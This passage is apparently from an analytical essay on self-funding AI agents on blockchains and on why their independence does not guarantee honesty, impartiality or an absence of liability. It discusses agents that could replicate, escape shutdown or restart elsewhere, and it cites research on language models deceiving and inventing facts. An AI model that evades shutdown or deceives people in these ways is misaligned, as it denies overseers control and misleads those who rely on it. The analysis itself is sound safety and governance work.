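A freeze also has to reach every copy. A developer at a cloud company told Hu and colleagues that it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't restart elsewhere. It is easier to freeze something that all the copies need, such as a shared wallet. If the copies have separate wallets, people would have to resort to what Hu and Fangting call quarantine, in which token issuers freeze an agent's funds and data services refuse to serve it.

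*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a design for an agent on a public blockchain, shows how the last means of stopping an agent can be removed without anyone intending it. The agent currently depends on a funder, an operator and a single key. Separate extensions would let it earn money, move its key into an enclave or split the key among several parties, and replace single-key control with a committee. Each is reasonable alone, but combined with another extension for creating offspring, they would produce a self-funding, self-replicating agent that no single operator could halt. The paper therefore calls the present dependencies "load-bearing for safety" and requires a vote-to-pause mechanism before the agent can earn and replicate. The mechanism has to come first because nobody has the authority to add it once an agent's code is fixed and its copies have their own money.

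## What independence implies about trust and responsibility

Even if an agent met all seven conditions, it would not follow that the agent won't cheat, that its acts are its own, that it is impartial, or that no one is liable for what it does. People tend to draw these conclusions from this kind of independence, but the conditions limit what people can do after launch, and a deployer can arrange a good deal beforehand.

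### "The agent will not cheat"

One developer told Hu and colleagues that AIs won't trick people as humans do, and another said that buyers needn't fear a sell-off because agents hold the keys. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. An agent cheats people only if someone makes it cheat.
2. No one can make an independent agent do anything.
3. So an independent agent will not cheat.

A deployer can profit from an agent's income after giving up control of the agent, even if all seven conditions hold throughout. For example, he could write an agent that sells cartoons, issue a crypto token for it, and program it to spend $1,000 of its income on the token every week. Before announcing the agent, he uses anonymous wallets to buy a tenth of the tokens for $1,000. He then launches the agent and permanently locks himself out. If the agent's fame raises the price tenfold, his tokens are worth $10,000. The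 agent alone could buy all of them from him in ten weeks, provided the price holds and nobody else sells. The money would come from customers who bought cartoons after he had given up control.

The argument uses "make" in two senses. The first premise is plausible only if making an agent cheat includes writing the rule in advance, and the second is true only if it doesn't.

Buyers can find the rule in the public code, but a rule like this looks harmless, because a project that buys its own tokens seems to be supporting the people who hold them. The code also doesn't show who owns the anonymous wallets. An enclave can't stop the deployer from selling off his tenth of the tokens, because it protects only the tokens in the agent's wallet and he keeps his somewhere else.

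The first developer has a point, because a language model has no personal use for stolen money, but models can mislead people without a human motive. Hu and colleagues cite research on deception and invented facts in language models. A depositor who loses money because a model invented a figure is no better off than one whose fund manager lied. Removing the manager also removes someone who fears prison or disgrace. Allen and colleagues note that AI agents respond less than humans do to legal, financial and reputational threats, and one interviewee said agents "lack a body to experience pain".

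A weaker conclusion does follow: after launch, no one can make the agent depart from its published code. Allen and colleagues similarly describe an enclave as a replacement for the promise to run certain code verbatim. The value of that promise depends on the code.

### "Its acts are its own"

The second argument concerns authorship:

1. A person who cannot intervene in an act is not its author.
2. The maker of an independent agent cannot intervene in its acts.
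3. So the acts are the agent's own and not the maker's.

The first premise is false. Someone who mails a threatening letter can't get it back, but he is still its author when it arrives. An agent's prompt can work the same way. One deployer might message his agent every Friday and tell it to praise a certain coin, while another writes "praise this coin every Friday" into the prompt and locks himself out. Both agents' followers read the same posts. If the coin's founder is arrested, only the first deployer can change the instruction, but the second is still just as much the author of his agent's posts.

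Most prompts are vaguer than this, and the model decides more.

| Line in the prompt | What the model decides | Who is the author of a post praising the coin |
|---|---|---|
| "Post this sentence every Friday", followed by the sentence | Nothing | The maker |
| "Praise this coin every Friday" | The wording | The maker, except for the wording |
| "Promote coins whose holders are kind to you" | Which coins, and when | The maker of the habit of promoting coins, but not of this choice |
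| "Be an entertaining character" | Nearly everything | Normally not the maker |

The last row includes "normally" because a maker can choose a vague prompt for its effects. He could write 200 harmless-looking character descriptions that never mention his coin, test each on a private copy of the agent, and launch the one that makes the agent praise the coin most often. This may well work, since research that Hu and colleagues cite finds that language models are hypersensitive to nudges. He would then have chosen the result as surely as if his prompt had mentioned the coin.

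How far the maker could predict the act and whether he chose the prompt because of it are therefore better guides than the wording. If the code, prompt and model are all public, outsiders can measure how predictable the act was by running a copy on the sort of messages the agent receives, 1,000 times with the suspicious line and 1,000 times without it. If the agent praises the coin in 950 runs with the line and in 10 without it, the line accounts for nearly all of the praise. They would have to compare a vague prompt with other vague prompts, and they still wouldn't know how many the maker had tried.

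An agent's behavior gets harder to predict as its memory fills up. Spore.fun's Adam and Eve started with identical code, and their makers could hardly have foreseen that the two would disagree about their offspring. So a maker's authorship of what an agent does probably weakens with time, though a standing order, such as to praise a coin every Friday, may stay effective for years.

A deployer who knows that his agent is unpredictable and makes it impossible to recall can be at fault for launching it, even if he did not choose the agent's actions and nobody could have foreseen the particular harm. Similarly, people blame a man who lets a dangerous dog loose for opening the gate, even though he did not make the dog bite.

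### "It is impartial"

Supporters of these agents hope that they will be fairer than human administrators. Hu and colleagues report the belief that verifiable algorithms can bring more fairness and consistency to public services, and they themselves call decentralized agents "manipulation-free". The underlying argument seems to be:

1. Decisions are partial because interested people interfere with them.
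2. No one can interfere with an independent agent's decisions.
3. So its decisions are impartial.

The second premise is roughly true by assumption, and it has some value. Nobody can call in a favor from the agent, and a corrupt official can't take bribes to influence its decisions. But interference is only one source of partiality. Models also pick up biases in training, and an agent that nobody can change keeps them.

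The choice of inputs can matter even more. Suppose 200 artists apply to an agent for a grant, and its code shows the model only those with at least 1,000 followers on X. Forty qualify, including the only five applicants who are friends of the deployer, and the agent picks one of the forty by a fair lottery. The chance that a friend wins is 12.5 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent if the agent had drawn from all 200 names, and the 160 excluded artists have no chance. The deployer could defend the follower minimum as a way to keep out fake accounts, and he might even believe it.

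Outsiders can check for some biases by testing a copy of the agent on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or language, and counting how often its answer changes. This test finds only the biases that somebody thought to look for.

DeepGov, a project that uses what it calls AI politicians to help distribute funding, makes the more defensible claim that its systems are open to inspection. In a talk analyzed by Hu and colleagues, co-founder David Dao said that people can see exactly how the AI politicians are configured, rerun their predictions, and trace every edit of their constitution on the code-sharing site GitHub. Bias is easier to deal with when people can see it. But the edits are possible only because humans stay in charge of the AI politicians. If a community discovered that an independent grants agent had ignored 160 of its artists, the community could prove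 the bias, but its only remedy would be to give its money to another agent.

### "No one is liable"

The fourth argument is about the law:

1. The law holds liable whoever controls an agent when it does harm.
2. No one controls an independent agent.
3. The agent itself cannot be liable, because it is not a legal person.
4. So no one is liable.

One developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues seems to accept that responsibility follows from control. Someone outside his team had launched a coin linked to the team's agent, but he said that "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". If control were the only ground for liability, his team could escape liability by giving up the off switch. That rule would reward deployers for making agents harder to stop, so courts have good reason to consider other grounds as well.

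American financial regulation depends on what a person does for others. FinCEN (2013), the US Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, sorted people who deal with virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. Exchangers and administrators generally count as money services businesses, which have duties such as registering with the bureau, but users do not. As Allen and colleagues explain, regulation has therefore applied mainly to the places where people swap crypto for ordinary money. An agent that spends its own ETH on hosting looks like a user, and one that pays other agents from its own wallet may never make such a swap.

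Allen and colleagues write that further guidance from FinCEN in 2019 classified anonymizing mixers, services that hide who paid whom, as money transmitters. RegTrax's *Application of FinCEN's Regulations to Certain Business Models Involving Convertible Virtual Currencies*, a summary on a Stanford Law School site, says the guidance created no new requirements and only applied existing rules to more kinds of business. If that is right, FinCEN could one day apply existing rules to agents too, and a program launched years earlier with unchangeable code might turn out to have been breaking them since it launched.

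### The Tornado Cash cases

Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, is the closest test so far of whether developers are responsible for software they can't control. Authorities say criminals laundered more than $7 billion through it, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm, one of its three founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions evasion charges, and prosecutors asked to retry him on those in October 2026.

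Storm's defense resembles the argument above. His lawyers say he wrote open-source code and did not control the protocol once it was deployed, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*. At an April 2026 hearing on his acquittal request, Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime in itself. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be. In a written filing, the prosecution stressed that Storm had deployed, maintained and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. The defense replied that maintaining a legal business used by ordinary people did not make him guilty of helping criminals who also used it, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. The judge did not rule that day.

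Under the prosecution's theory, a deployer who launches an agent and then leaves it alone has a stronger defense than Storm, because he doesn't maintain or update anything. But he still deployed it, and a jury may see any early tokens he kept as much like fees. After the verdict, Justice Department official Matthew Galeotti said that writing code without malicious intent is not a crime, and that the department would no longer authorize new prosecutions over truly decentralized protocols that merely automate transactions between users. The department can change this policy, and the New York prosecutors continued their case despite it.

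The Dutch case is less comforting for deployers. In May 2024 a court sentenced another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for laundering $2.2 billion. Crypto Valley Journal quotes the judge as calling the service "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals". Discussing both prosecutions, Allen and colleagues say that the argument depends on the effort of running the service rather than on writing the original contracts. That description fits Storm's case better than it fits the Dutch judge's words, which are about design, and a deployer settles the design before giving up control.

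What a deployer tells people may also matter. On 16 November 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who had taken about $25 million from Ethereum trading bots in 12 seconds. According to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026), she found that prosecutors had not proved a material false statement, which wire fraud requires. The deployer of the cartoon agent might try the same defense if he had published the token rule and promised nothing, but it would be much weaker if he had told buyers that no human stood to profit. The case is only a loose guide, since the brothers outwitted other traders' software and sold nothing to the public. Still, it suggests that claiming independence carries its own legal risk, because a deployer who says no human can use the account while he keeps an access token has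 made a false statement that buyers may rely on.

### Does the deployer stay responsible?

Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a human or an institution remains responsible for whatever an agent does under delegated authority, and that the agent is only the operational actor, which finance doesn't need to treat as a legal person. This is convincing for a bank whose software buys price data. But Gong writes about financial infrastructure rather than case law, and he pairs responsibility with spending caps, emergency revocation and human approval above certain amounts. A deployer who has locked himself out can't revoke anything. He can be responsible for launching the agent, but it is hard to argue that it still acts on his behalf five years later.

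Allen and colleagues write that if no human directs an agent's transactions, it is unclear to whom rules aimed at operators would apply. Hu and colleagues list four obstacles: the agent runs on a borderless network, its design resists outside control, punishing the deployer may not stop it, and it has no legal personality. Only the last bears on whether anyone is liable. The others make a judgment hard to enforce, as would an anonymous deployer. A victim may not care about the difference, since she doesn't get her money back either way. But it matters for the argument, because people see that no one can collect, as is often true with independent agents, and mistakenly conclude that no one is liable.

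A deployer probably remains answerable for harm that he designed or could have foreseen, whatever he later did with the keys. The law gives little basis for assigning responsibility for harm that a careful deployer could not have foreseen.

One proposal in the literature Allen and colleagues cite is to give blockchain systems legal personality. A victim could then sue the agent and claim its assets. But a court officer can't open an enclave, so the agent would pay only if its code, or a contract holding its money, were written to carry out court judgments. Anyone who could issue or forge such a judgment would then have some control over the wallet. Andy Ayrey considered a more conventional arrangement for Truth Terminal, in which a charitable trust would own its assets. Trustees would guide and supervise the agent, and victims would have someone to sue.

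### What a counterpart can rely on

An agent's independence can assure the people who deal with it that certain parties cannot interfere in certain ways for a certain time. For example, a depositor might be able to say, "Until 9 March, when the next update can take effect, the deployer cannot withdraw my money or change the trading rules, as long as the chip is secure and the code has no security holes." If the agent met all seven conditions, she could drop the date and add that the host operator and the platforms cannot interfere either.

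The assurance doesn't remove the need for trust. Hu and colleagues note that "trustless" systems often just move trust to code, hardware or governance. Gong similarly argues that blockchains make specific claims auditable but don't make agents trustworthy.

The value of the assurance depends on which risks worry the depositor. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the deployer would steal her money and a 10 per cent chance that the agent's trades would lose it. If the two risks are independent, she has a 19 per cent chance of losing it (1 − 0.9²). Locking out the deployer reduces this to 10 per cent. If she already trusted the deployer but thought the agent had a 30 per cent chance of losing her money, the enclave would not reduce her risk. It might even increase it, because the deployer could no longer step in to stop a bad trade.
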